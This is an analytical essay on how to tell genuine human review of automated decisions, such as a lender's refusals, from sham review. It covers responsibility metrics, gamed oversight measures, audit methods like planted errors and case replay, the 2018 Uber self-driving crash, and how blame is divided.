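A clerk who overturns 20 refusals at random scores more than three times as high as one who reads every file and corrects four, and the only clerk with a perfect score decides every case by tossing a coin. The clerk who reads carefully and agrees with every automated decision scores 0. That is defensible if the score is meant to measure the clerk's effect on outcomes, because the applicants would have received the same answers without the clerk. But the score cannot show whether anyone considered their cases, since the clerk who read nothing also scores 0.

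The score reflects only hard-to-predict differences between the person's decisions and the machine's recommendations, and it does not measure judgement. A clerk who reversed all 1,000 recommendations would also score 0, because anyone who knew a recommendation could predict the clerk's decision.

An average can also hide people whose cases nobody considered. In the early filter example, if the clerk refuses a quarter of the 800 applicants who pass the filter, the human share for the whole process is about 0.67, although nobody looked at the other 200 applicants.

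### When a low share is the right one

Douer and Meyer applied their formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and whose operator can overrule either classification. They assumed that the operator was rational, knew how accurate the machine was, had a separate source of information and wanted the results the machine was designed to produce.

The operator often had a small share, despite having the final word. The share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and was close to 0 when the machine was more than three times as good. When the two were equally good, the share was 40–60% if both were accurate and 60–80% if both were poor. It made no difference whether the operator had to approve an attack or could only stop one, because the model leaves out time and assumes that the operator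 considers every case.

These results suggest that a law shouldn't set a minimum human share. As the machine improves, a sensible person follows it more often and the share falls, so keeping the share up would mean overruling good advice.

People sometimes give their own judgement too much weight even without legal pressure. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 participants to act as factory inspectors and reject defective items, which tended to be longer than intact ones, with advice from a classification system. When participants who were poor at the task worked with an accurate system, their best possible human share was 12%, but their actual share averaged 46%. This overreliance on their own judgement left them doing worse than if they had simply followed the system.

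In one real control room, the ideal share was exactly 0. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy in which an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. A false alert can ruin a tank of milk, but only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators thought they could judge a tank's state correctly nine times in ten. Given these figures, even an operator who suspects that the tank is full should trust the alert, because stopping to check costs more on average than occasionally ruining a tank of milk.

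A lender's clerk can do better than the dairy operator if the file contains information the model didn't use, but the human share doesn't show whether the clerk looked for it.

### Scoring a single decision

An applicant who complains about one refusal can't use the entropy formula, because it needs the frequencies of many outcomes. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposed two measures for investigating a single past event.

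Douer and Meyer estimate how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. In their example, a system warns of a problem that turns out to be real. The chance of a problem was 72% based on the warning alone and 1% based on the person's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the person's figure. Using a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, Douer and Meyer put the person's share at 79%.

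The other measure compares the chosen action with the best one available, given what the person knew and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The best action scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0. The person in the example ignored the warning and suffered a loss but still scored 1, because ignoring it was the better choice when the chance of a problem was only 8%.

This is a fairer way to judge a reviewer than by the outcome of the case. But to use either measure, an investigator must first establish what the person observed, and the 79% also assumes that the person combined the information rationally. If the lender's clerk never opened a file that happened to support the refusal, an investigator who assumed that the clerk had read it would give the decision the highest score.

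### Overrides, minutes and questions

Organisations are more likely to use simpler measures, since they can take most of them straight from a log. The table shows how a clerk could meet a target for each measure without reading a file.

| Measure | A possible target | A way to meet it without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overturn at least 5% of refusals | Overturn the ten refusals closest to the cut-off |
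| Review time | Keep each file open for ten minutes | Open several files at once and do other work |
| Questions answered | Answer five questions per file | Copy five figures from the application form |
| Written comments | Leave a comment on each file | Paste "income checked" 200 times |
| Human share | Reach at least 0.1 | Overturn 20 refusals at random |

The lender could also manufacture overrides. If it raised the system's cut-off from 540 to 545 and told the clerk to approve everyone from 540 to 544, the same people would get loans as before, but the log would record the clerk's approvals as human corrections.

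An override target can also hurt applicants, because a clerk can meet it by refusing people the system would have approved for a loan. Sargeant and colleagues find the risk of discrimination most troubling when the model's favourable prediction was uncertain, since the clerk's overrides may fall mostly on one group.

Review time is harder to fake if the software lets the clerk open only one file at a time. The lender would then have to pay for the full 33 hours of work and would save nothing if the clerk skipped the reading. But the clerk could still look at a phone for ten minutes. Very short times are better evidence than long ones because they can rule out a proper review, as did the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial.

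Comment counts can be informative as long as nobody is trying to raise them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of proposed code changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around 50%. A lack of comments doesn't prove neglect, but such a fall is a good reason to investigate. If the company rewarded comments, the share with comments could rise again without reviewers doing a better job.

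Some proposals therefore combine the counts with checks on the quality of the human review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval times, edits and rejections alongside the quality of a sample of reviews. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for qualitative reviews of cases, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

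An experiment with used-car prices supports that caution. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether each of 16 asking prices was reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants had to look at each advert for at least 20 seconds. About two thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice, and they were right less often than the AI alone, even though their override rate of 30.5% might look like vigorous review.

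### Overriding the machine when it is wrong

A better measure would count an override as a success only if the machine was wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about using AI to write and test software, comes closer to this by comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. By its standard, an operator who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing the machine's decisions.

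That goes too far, since the dairy's ideal operator never overrides an alert that is sometimes false. The two rates can also match by accident. If the system wrongly refuses four of the lender's 200 applicants and the clerk overturns four refusals at random, both rates are 2%, but the clerk would correct a wrong refusal only about once every 12 or 13 days.

Researchers avoid this problem by checking each decision separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and explain why a person's rate of agreeing with an AI, or of switching to its answer, doesn't show whether the person was right to do so. Ten of the studies used a pair of measures that require the person to give an answer before seeing the advice:

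- **Relative self-reliance.** When the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the person keep the original answer?
- **Relative AI reliance.** When the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the person switch?

Suppose 20 of the lender's 200 refusals are wrong. Before seeing the recommendations, the clerk would lend to 15 of those 20 applicants, and afterwards still lends to 12 of them. The clerk's relative self-reliance is 12 out of 15, or 80%. The clerk would also have lent to 10 of the 180 people whom the system rightly refused, but accepts the refusal for 9 of them after seeing the recommendations. The clerk's relative AI reliance is therefore 9 out of 10, or 90%.

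These measures are much harder to game with a simple trick. A clerk who always gives way to the system scores 0% on self-reliance, one who never gives way scores 0% on AI reliance, and one who tosses a coin scores about 50% on each. But the measures leave out the five wrong refusals that the clerk agreed with from the start, and a clerk whose first answers always matched the system's would have no score. So a regulator would also want to know that the clerk corrected 12 of the 20 errors.

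The accuracy of the final decisions is not enough to show how well people check the AI. In the car experiment, participants who saw the most detailed advice were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw the least detailed advice. Yet they overrode only 35% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the least detail overrode 44%. The difference in mistakes caught may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that more detail improved checking. Participants who saw the most detail were right more often because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

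### Who knows the right answer?

All of these scores require someone to know which recommendations were wrong. Mishra and colleagues had three car experts judge the prices in advance. A lender can use repayment to check recommendations only for the applicants it accepted because, as *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains, it can't observe whether the people it rejected would have repaid. In the 2012 data that Mansouri (2026) used in *Hidden Tails*, the American lender LendingClub had rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications.

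More records of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Mansouri gives an example of two prediction models that perform equally well on the known outcomes, but either could be far worse than the other depending on the missing outcomes. The lender could learn some of the missing outcomes by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the losses.

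The missing outcomes also hide one kind of mistake a clerk can make. The lender finds out when a clerk overturns a refusal and the borrower defaults, but nobody finds out when a clerk upholds the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. If a manager judged reviews by repayment, the clerk would be safer agreeing with every refusal.

Even a known repayment record doesn't show whether an individual decision was right. Lending to someone with a 95% chance of repaying may be sensible, even though one in 20 such borrowers will default. Experts could instead judge the files without seeing the system's recommendation or the clerk's. Three experts spending ten minutes on each of 20 files would need ten hours in total. They might disagree about close cases, but they could usually agree on a clear error, such as the system counting a debt the applicant had already repaid. A lender can also plant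 files with such errors, so that it knows the right answers in advance.

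## Proving that involvement is genuine

A lender can test how well its clerks review files by planting errors in them. It may then have to convince a regulator that the review is genuine, or convince an applicant who suspects that nobody read the application.

An organization can easily prove that a clerk was present by producing an employment contract, a login and a name on each decision. To prove that the clerk matters, it must show that the results would differ if the clerk clicked without reading, if the software discarded the clerk's answers, or if there were no clerk.

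Chiodo and colleagues find the same asymmetry in their classification. A developer can show that a system gives a person a final choice by pointing to the step where this happens. To show that the choice is an endpoint action, the developer must also prove that the system doesn't already determine the result by itself. An example can't prove that, so someone has to analyse the whole process.

If the clerk overturned a refusal and the applicant got the loan, that proves the clerk made a difference in that one case. But a lender that wants all 200 of the day's refusals to count as human decisions is making a claim about every file, and four good corrections are weak evidence about the other 196.

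### No general test for a real query

Part of proving that involvement is genuine is showing that a program's queries are real, meaning that different answers leave different sets of final outputs possible. A regulator cannot build a tool that checks this for every program by reading its code. Chiodo and colleagues say only that the analysis is hard. The argument below, which illustrates why no such tool can exist, isn't theirs.

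Take any program *M*, and build a second program that does the following:

1. It asks a person for an answer, *a*, which is 0 or 1.
2. It asks the person for a whole number, *n*.
3. It runs *M* for *n* steps.
4. It outputs B if *a* is 1 and *M* has halted by then. Otherwise it outputs A.

If a person answers 0 to the first query, the output is always A. If they answer 1, the output is also A unless *M* halts within *n* steps. If *M* never halts, A is the only possible output, so the first query isn't real. If *M* halts after 5,000 steps, a person who answers 1 and then 6,000 gets B, which nobody who answers 0 can get. The first query is therefore real exactly when *M* eventually halts.

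Anyone with a tool that recognised real queries in every program could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether *M* ever stops, they would build this second program and run the tool on it. No algorithm can do that for every *M*, so no algorithm can recognise real queries in every program. The second program always finishes, because it runs *M* for only *n* steps, so this limit applies even to software that never hangs.

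Longer testing doesn't solve this. An inspector who kept trying larger values of *n* would eventually see B if the query were real, but would never know when to stop if it weren't. A small change to the program reverses the problem. Suppose that after the answer 0 it outputs A if *n* is odd and B if *n* is even, and treats the answer 1 as before. Both outputs are now always possible after 0, so the first query is real exactly when *M* never halts, which no amount of testing can confirm.

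The proof depends on numbers of unlimited size, which no lender's system accepts. Forms have a finite number of fields and computers have finite memory, so an inspector could in principle try every possible input. For a clerk who chooses "lend" or "refuse", two runs per file are enough, or 400 for the day's refusals. If the clerk answers 20 yes-or-no questions, a computer doing 1,000 runs a second could try every combination in under 18 minutes, but with 40 questions it would need about 35 years.

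Few lenders ask their clerks 40 separate questions about an applicant, so the practical obstacles are usually cost, access to the software and its old data, and the clerk's behaviour, which isn't in the code. The proof is still a reason for a regulator to distrust any vendor that offers to certify human involvement in every possible system from source code alone.

### What each kind of evidence can expose

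An inspector can choose from at least five kinds of evidence, each better for detecting some of the lender's arrangements than others.

| Evidence | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Bulk sign-off, if the clerk's screen offers only "release" and "hold"; the early filter, if a diagram shows where it sits | A live system that differs from the documents |
| Logs | A veto window in which nobody opened a file; an ignored answer, if the clerk wrote "lend" and the applicant got a refusal | Whether the clerk read a file that was open |
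| Replay with a changed answer | The ignored answer, because the result stays the same | Whether the clerk would ever give a different answer |
| Planted errors | Unread files, which separates careful agreement from rubber-stamping | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Interviews with reviewers | The pointless question, because the clerk can describe the task | Anything the clerk doesn't know or won't admit |

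Logs are the easiest of these to collect once the system is running. In its draft guidance, the ICO already asks organisations to record how and when a person took part. *Human review*, the ICO's set of recommended controls for organisations that use AI, also calls for logs of each override and the reasons for it, and of what reviewers considered in reaching their decisions. A log of overrides alone would omit the careful clerk's 196 agreements. A log can reveal an ignored answer only if it records both the clerk's verdict and the result the applicant received, and only when the two differ. If the clerk and the system agreed all month, the log would look the same whether or not the software used the clerk's verdicts.

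An inspector can test whether a clerk's involvement was genuine by replaying an old case. The inspector changes the clerk's decision from "refuse" to "lend", leaves everything else alone and runs the software again. If the result is still a refusal, the clerk had no say. The lender must have kept the version of the model in use that day and the data it used, or the result may change for some other reason.

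The inspector should change the answer only to one an honest clerk might have written, or the pointless question will pass the replay. A dishonest lender could also hand over a test copy that follows the clerk's answer when the live system doesn't. To guard against this, the inspector could put a fictitious applicant through the live queue and see which letter arrives.

Replay concerns the clerk's power, but planted errors are the best evidence of the clerk's conduct, because only a clerk who reads the file can find them. Suppose the lender hides ten fictitious refusals with clear errors among a month's real ones. A clerk who reads nothing will miss all ten, and even an attentive clerk will miss some. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of misspelt figures. At that rate, a clerk who reads every file would catch about eight of the ten, and one who reads half of them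 would catch about four. But a clerk who skips one file in ten would catch seven or eight, so the test can't detect small lapses without many more planted files.

Ten planted files a month add little to the clerks' reading. Making the files convincing takes more work, because the bank statements and credit record must match. Clerks soon learn to spot planted files if they all contain a repaid debt, and a lender that sets its own test can choose errors that nobody could miss. It would be better for an inspector to set the test, using mistakes the system has made and keeping the date secret.

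The ICO lists a related exercise, which it calls "mystery shopping", as optional. It describes giving deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. That would test whether clerks hold to a sound judgement under pressure, but it wouldn't catch a clerk who never disagrees. To catch that clerk, the lender needs errors in the recommendations themselves.

Planted files can also reveal faults that have nothing to do with the clerk. If the clerk spots the error and writes "lend" but the applicant's letter is a refusal, the software is not using the clerk's decision. If the planted file never reaches the clerk, an earlier filter has removed it.

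Interviews are less decisive, but they can explain the other results. A clerk who missed eight errors may say that a manager complains whenever the queue passes 50 files. Asking about one particular refusal and what would have changed the clerk's mind is more useful than asking a general question such as "do you review each case?", which invites the clerk to repeat the job description. Clerks may still protect themselves or their employer. They may also be sincerely wrong about their own influence, for example if they don't know that the software discards their answers.

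### What 84% of businesses said about checking

The best-known British figures on human oversight of AI come from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a study for the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and asked the 700 that used AI how much human oversight they applied to its outputs or decisions.

| Answer | Share of the 700 |
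|---|---|
| Significant input or checking | 67% |
| Some | 17% |
| A little | 10% |
| None | 2% |
| It varies | 1% |
| Don't know | 3% |

The widely quoted 84% combines the "significant" and "some" answers. It is good evidence that businesses think people should check what AI produces, or at least prefer to say so, but it can't show whether the checking is real.

The wording combines "input" with "checking". Someone who types a detailed request into a chatbot and copies out the answer has arguably given significant input without checking anything. Interviewers also spoke to the person responsible for technology, who may never have watched a reviewer at work. Most of the answers probably weren't about decisions like a loan refusal, since 85% of the businesses used AI to process or generate text, and far fewer used other kinds. A manager who proofreads an AI-generated blog post has checked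 an AI output, but the post doesn't decide anyone's application.

DSIT also commissioned 100 longer interviews, which gave more mixed results. Most businesses said someone always reviewed the outputs, but they usually left this to whoever had used the tool. Only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. Some had no oversight and felt they didn't need any.

The answers also depend heavily on who is asked and how. The ICO's recruitment study cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That figure is hard to compare with DSIT's 2% because the respondents and question were different, but it is a reason not to treat 2% as the share of decisions that nobody checks. In finance, the ICO cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which only 2% of automated decision-making uses were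 fully autonomous. The other 98% presumably involve people in some way, which could be anything from careful agreement to bulk sign-off.

The ICO looked beyond employers' statements and found that they could not consistently show how they kept hiring managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications. Even a sincere assurance that someone checks the scores is therefore a reason to examine the process and does not replace that examination.

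### Checklists or experiments

Regulators will soon need a routine way to check whether human involvement is genuine. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between two ways to test compliance with the AI Act's rule on human oversight. An auditor can work through a checklist or run an experiment to see whether the overseers catch errors.

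Their sample checklist covers whether the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. The lender that signs off decisions in bulk could tick all three items after a one-afternoon course. Adding items would help, but the list has no natural end, because an auditor could also ask about the overseer's skills, the length of a shift and many other details.

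In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and override correctly, all of which the checklist only assumes. Langer and colleagues warn that such experiments require experts in behavioural research, that findings from one workplace may not apply in another, and that nobody has established how often to repeat the test. A new version of the model or a new team of clerks could invalidate earlier results.

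They suggest combining the two by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear answer. But a sham can tick every box and so avoid the experiment. Random selection or warning signs in the logs, such as 50 approvals in ten seconds, would be better triggers.

Published guidance still tends to rely on checklists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives recruiters a list of questions about the AI Act's oversight rule. One is whether oversight takes place after each critical step or only at the end. A truthful answer should reveal an early filter. Another is whether the design includes measures such as mandatory human intervention steps, but bulk sign-off would count as such a step.

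*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to verification methods and labels each method a control, such as a documented procedure, or a test of how the system behaves. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, including confirming that a person can take over and keeping logs that reveal tampering. For technical robustness, five of the seven methods are tests, and one of these is injecting faults to see whether the system copes. Planting errors in a clerk's queue tests the clerk in the same way. Buscemi and colleagues don't present their list as exhaustive, but the contrast suggests that engineers are much less used to testing the people who oversee machines than the machines themselves.

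European standards bodies were still writing the technical standards for the Act when both papers appeared in 2025. Langer and colleagues warn that without such standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could later justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. The lender could prevent this by writing down in advance how many planted errors its clerks must catch.

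*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a seminar whose participants proposed comparing a system's performance with and without oversight, and planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable. The comparison tests whether the process would work the same without the person. The lender could send the same ten flawed files through the system alone and then through its clerks. If all ten applicants are refused both times, the test has detected no effect from the clerks' involvement.

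### Who should have to prove it

The lender controls the software, the logs and the clerks, while a refused applicant has only a letter. If the applicant had to prove that nobody read the file, the lender could almost always get away with a sham review.

According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the EU's planned AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants by adapting court procedure to the difficulties of evidence about AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and has proposed no successor. The paper concludes that until late 2027 contracts will settle whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. A contract may protect a bank that buys software and insists on testing it, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who has no contract with either the supplier or the bank. The conclusion also overlooks data protection law, which already requires organisations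 to be able to demonstrate that they handle personal data lawfully.

There is a good case for making the lender prove that human involvement is genuine whenever it relies on that involvement to escape the rules. The lender designed the process and can collect the evidence as it goes, far more cheaply than an outsider could reconstruct it. Wrongly accepting a sham review also does more harm than wrongly treating a real one as automated. The first mistake by a British regulator would leave up to 200 people a day with neither the safeguards nor a human judgement, while the second would make the lender provide safeguards that its applicants didn't strictly need.

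The balance is closer in the EU, where the same mistake could make an honest lender's decisions unlawful, but the lender still holds nearly all the evidence.

Nobody can strictly prove a claim about every file, so the regulator should ask the lender for a reasonable sample: some replays, some planted errors, and logs that connect each clerk's verdict to the applicant's result. It shouldn't accept design documents and training certificates alone, because then the burden of proof would mostly produce more paperwork.

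A small lender needs a lighter version of this test. If it refuses five people a week, ten planted files would triple the clerk's work that week, and the clerk would probably notice. An inspector could instead go through all five real files with the clerk in under an hour.

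## Who answers for a sham review

When an inspector has shown that a lender's review was a sham, the clerk is the easiest person to blame, because the clerk's name is on every refusal. But other people chose the software, set the workload and wrote the letters to applicants.

### Four wrongs

A sham review can wrong people in four ways, and each can happen with or without intent.

| Wrong | How it could happen by accident | What would make it deliberate |
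|---|---|---|
| Asking for a judgement and discarding it | A software update breaks the link between the clerk's verdict and the letter | A manager knows this and keeps the clerk's screen for show |
| Acting against the judgement | Two programs store "lend" and "refuse" under opposite codes | Someone reverses the verdicts on purpose |
| Setting a task that nobody could do | Applications double and nobody hires more clerks | A manager knows that the files need 33 hours and allows eight |
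| Telling applicants that a person decided | The letter's author believes that the clerks decide | The author knows that they don't |

Intent affects how much blame someone deserves, but an applicant loses the same thing either way.

Discarding a judgement can be acceptable. For example, a lender might collect clerks' verdicts only to compare them with a new model's, as long as it tells the clerks and doesn't count the decisions as human. It is wrong to let people believe that the verdicts affect the decisions. This harms the clerk as well as the applicant, because the clerk's careful notes may later be used as evidence that a person decided.

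Acting against the clerk's verdict is worse, because the better the clerk judges, the more good applicants the system refuses. A manager who overrules a clerk for stated reasons is different, because the manager has made a judgement and can defend it. A lender also can't claim for long that this is an accident, since it would find the fault as soon as it compared a few verdicts with the letters that followed.

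The third wrong doesn't require intent, because anyone can do the arithmetic. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a regulator who requires a task that people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty. Even when the task is feasible, reviewers can be blamed whichever way they decide. In Htin's example, social workers are blamed for overriding a child welfare algorithm if a tragedy follows, and for obeying it if it discriminates.

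A false statement about who decided is a lie only if the person making it knows it is false, but an honest mistake can also harm the applicant, because people who think a person has already considered their case are less likely to ask for the human review that the law offers. A letter can also mislead with a true statement, such as "a member of our team approved this decision" when that person signed off on decisions in bulk.

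Separating the meanings of "responsible" helps to divide the blame. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. They warn that blaming whoever is causally closest to a harm can be scapegoating, because causing something is not enough to make a person liable or blameworthy.

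The developer should answer for what the software does with a verdict and for telling the lender about it. The lender should answer for the clerks' workload, the letters and any failure to test the system. The clerk should answer only for files they failed to judge despite having the time, information and authority to do so.

A clerk may also have an excuse for some errors but not others. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a hiring executive who rejects a candidate on the advice of an accredited system. He has good reason to think the system is unbiased, but it is biased against Black women. Kozlovski reports the argument that the executive isn't accountable for the discrimination because he couldn't have known what he was doing. The lender's clerk could make the same argument about a bias hidden in the credit score, but not about overlooking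 a repaid debt that was plain from a file the clerk had time to read.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a name to cases in which people blame someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator bears the blame, which protects the technological system, according to an event notice from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen by accident or by design.

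Bulk sign-off makes it easy for a lender to shift blame to the reviewer. If the refusals turn out to be discriminatory, the lender can point out that a clerk approved every one, retrain the clerk and keep the system. A sham reviewer can therefore help a lender by making its decisions seem exempt from the rules on automated decisions, and later by taking the blame for them.

### The 2018 Uber crash

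On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The case is separate from Uber's disputes over drivers' accounts. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

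| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches between "vehicle" and "other", ignoring her earlier positions at each change |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | The system detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
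| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

Nobody could have prevented the crash by reacting to that alert. The car would have needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 mph. Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the operator to handle real emergencies in the meantime.

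But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and a television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

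The task was therefore possible that night, but people do it badly. The NTSB found that research consistently shows humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and miss more of them when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. The lender's clerk is in a similar position, able to read any one of the day's 200 files but not all of them.

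Uber could have made the task safer. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and the braking, and began monitoring in real time where the operator was looking.

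The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The board's reports don't assign legal fault. Polk (2019), the prosecutor who reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons in her letter. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide and, in July 2023, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

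Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that civil as well as criminal liability fell on Vasquez, and that the law failed to hold Uber accountable "in any way or form". *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reported that a lawyer for Herzberg's family said the matter had been resolved eleven days after the crash. The terms are secret and a settlement isn't a finding of fault, but the company faced a civil claim. Arizona also suspended Uber's testing.

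They also call Vasquez a scapegoat, though a footnote makes an exception for people who are provably malicious or seriously negligent. Streaming a programme while supervising a test car might well fall within that exception. Vasquez can deserve blame and still have carried too much of it, since she alone was prosecuted for a crash that her employer had contributed to.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to work out what a system must be like for someone to answer for it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from the debate over autonomous weapons:

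- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation.

Kozlovski explains that tracing requires that person to understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. To meet this condition, a company must give a safety driver suitable training and a practical way to act, not just declare the driver responsible.

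Kozlovski divides tracking into three steps, which are identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and acting on them. For the applicant whose bank statement proves that the debt behind the refusal no longer exists, bulk sign-off fails at the first step because nobody opens the file. When the clerk's answer is ignored, the process fails only at the third step. The clerk finds the statement, weighs it and writes "lend", but the software sends a refusal anyway.

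Tracking doesn't require a reviewer, though. Software that read bank statements and removed repaid debts would respond to the same reason with nobody present, so a system could track well and still make solely automated decisions. The condition also depends on whose reasons count. Writers on the subject use "moral reasons" loosely to include goals and plans as well as values, and a lender might say that its system perfectly tracks the goal of cutting costs. An applicant gains little unless fair treatment is among the reasons the system must track.

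A sham review can satisfy tracing. The clerk who releases batches probably doesn't understand the score well enough to qualify, but the manager who designed the process may understand it completely and accept responsibility for it. The refusals then trace back to the manager, even though nobody has read a file.

When the system ignores the clerk's verdict, the clerk can't be the person whom tracing requires, because the clerk wrongly believes the verdict counts. If a manager told the developer to discard the verdicts, tracing leads to the two of them, because both know how the system works. If a faulty update caused the problem and nobody noticed, tracing may lead to no one, because nobody understands what the system now does. The lender should still answer for failing to check. Tracing is therefore more useful for finding who should answer for a decision than for establishing that anyone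 reviewed it.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Chiodo and colleagues accept that asking people questions throughout a calculation reveals the intermediate steps but makes it hard to say which step led to a bad result. Each answer changes what the system does next, and each question changes how the person sees the case. They call this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it "unavoidable". They argue that logs may not help, because a record of an answer doesn't show what difference the answer made.

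An inspector can often find out whether an answer changed the outcome by replaying the case with different answers. Suppose a loan applicant starts with a score of 530 and needs 540. Three clerks each answer one question, and each favourable answer adds five points. All three wrongly give unfavourable answers, and the system refuses the loan. Correcting any one answer raises the score only to 535, so each clerk can truthfully say that the loan would still have been refused if they had answered correctly.

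Porter and colleagues recommend a test that deals with this. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. Here any two unfavourable answers are enough for a refusal, but one alone is not, so all three clerks helped to cause the refusal. The inspector can establish this by running all eight combinations of answers.

Replay works less well if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the log can't show how the clerk would have answered a question that was never asked. The inspector could ask several clerks what they would have said, but that gives only an estimate. The difficulty Chiodo and colleagues identified is real for long, branching exchanges.

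The lender can add a human step without making responsibility harder to assign. It could record one clerk's answers to two fixed questions, then pass them with the whole file to a second clerk, who makes the final decision. The answers would explain more than a bare score does, and an inspector would know who made the decision and what information they had.

Simpler set-ups don't always make responsibility clear either. They make it easy to see who was operating the system, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. Chiodo and colleagues put the Uber car in their simplest category, trivial monitoring, yet lawyers were still arguing about the company's share of the blame five years after the crash. "Common" would be a more accurate word than "unavoidable".

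### The asbestos cases

Courts can sometimes divide liability even when nobody can establish who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues take British asbestos cases as their model. Workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. A single fibre can trigger the disease, so doctors couldn't tell which employer's asbestos had caused it. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk.

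In 2006 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, confirmed that each employer should pay in proportion to the risk it had contributed. The Compensation Act 2006 then let workers recover the full amount from one employer, which could seek contributions from the others. The change matters if an employer has gone out of business. A worker with a £100,000 claim, whose only surviving employer accounted for 30% of the exposure, would get £30,000 under the court's rule and £100,000 under the Act.

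A similar rule would let a refused applicant claim everything from the lender without having to work out whether the lender or its software supplier was at fault. The lender could then pursue the supplier. But the analogy has several weaknesses. Courts can roughly divide the risk from asbestos by years of exposure, but they have no similar measure for comparing biased data with a tired clerk. Some legal scholars also criticise the asbestos rulings for resting on public policy instead of legal principle. English negligence law is also much more reluctant to compensate financial loss than bodily injury.

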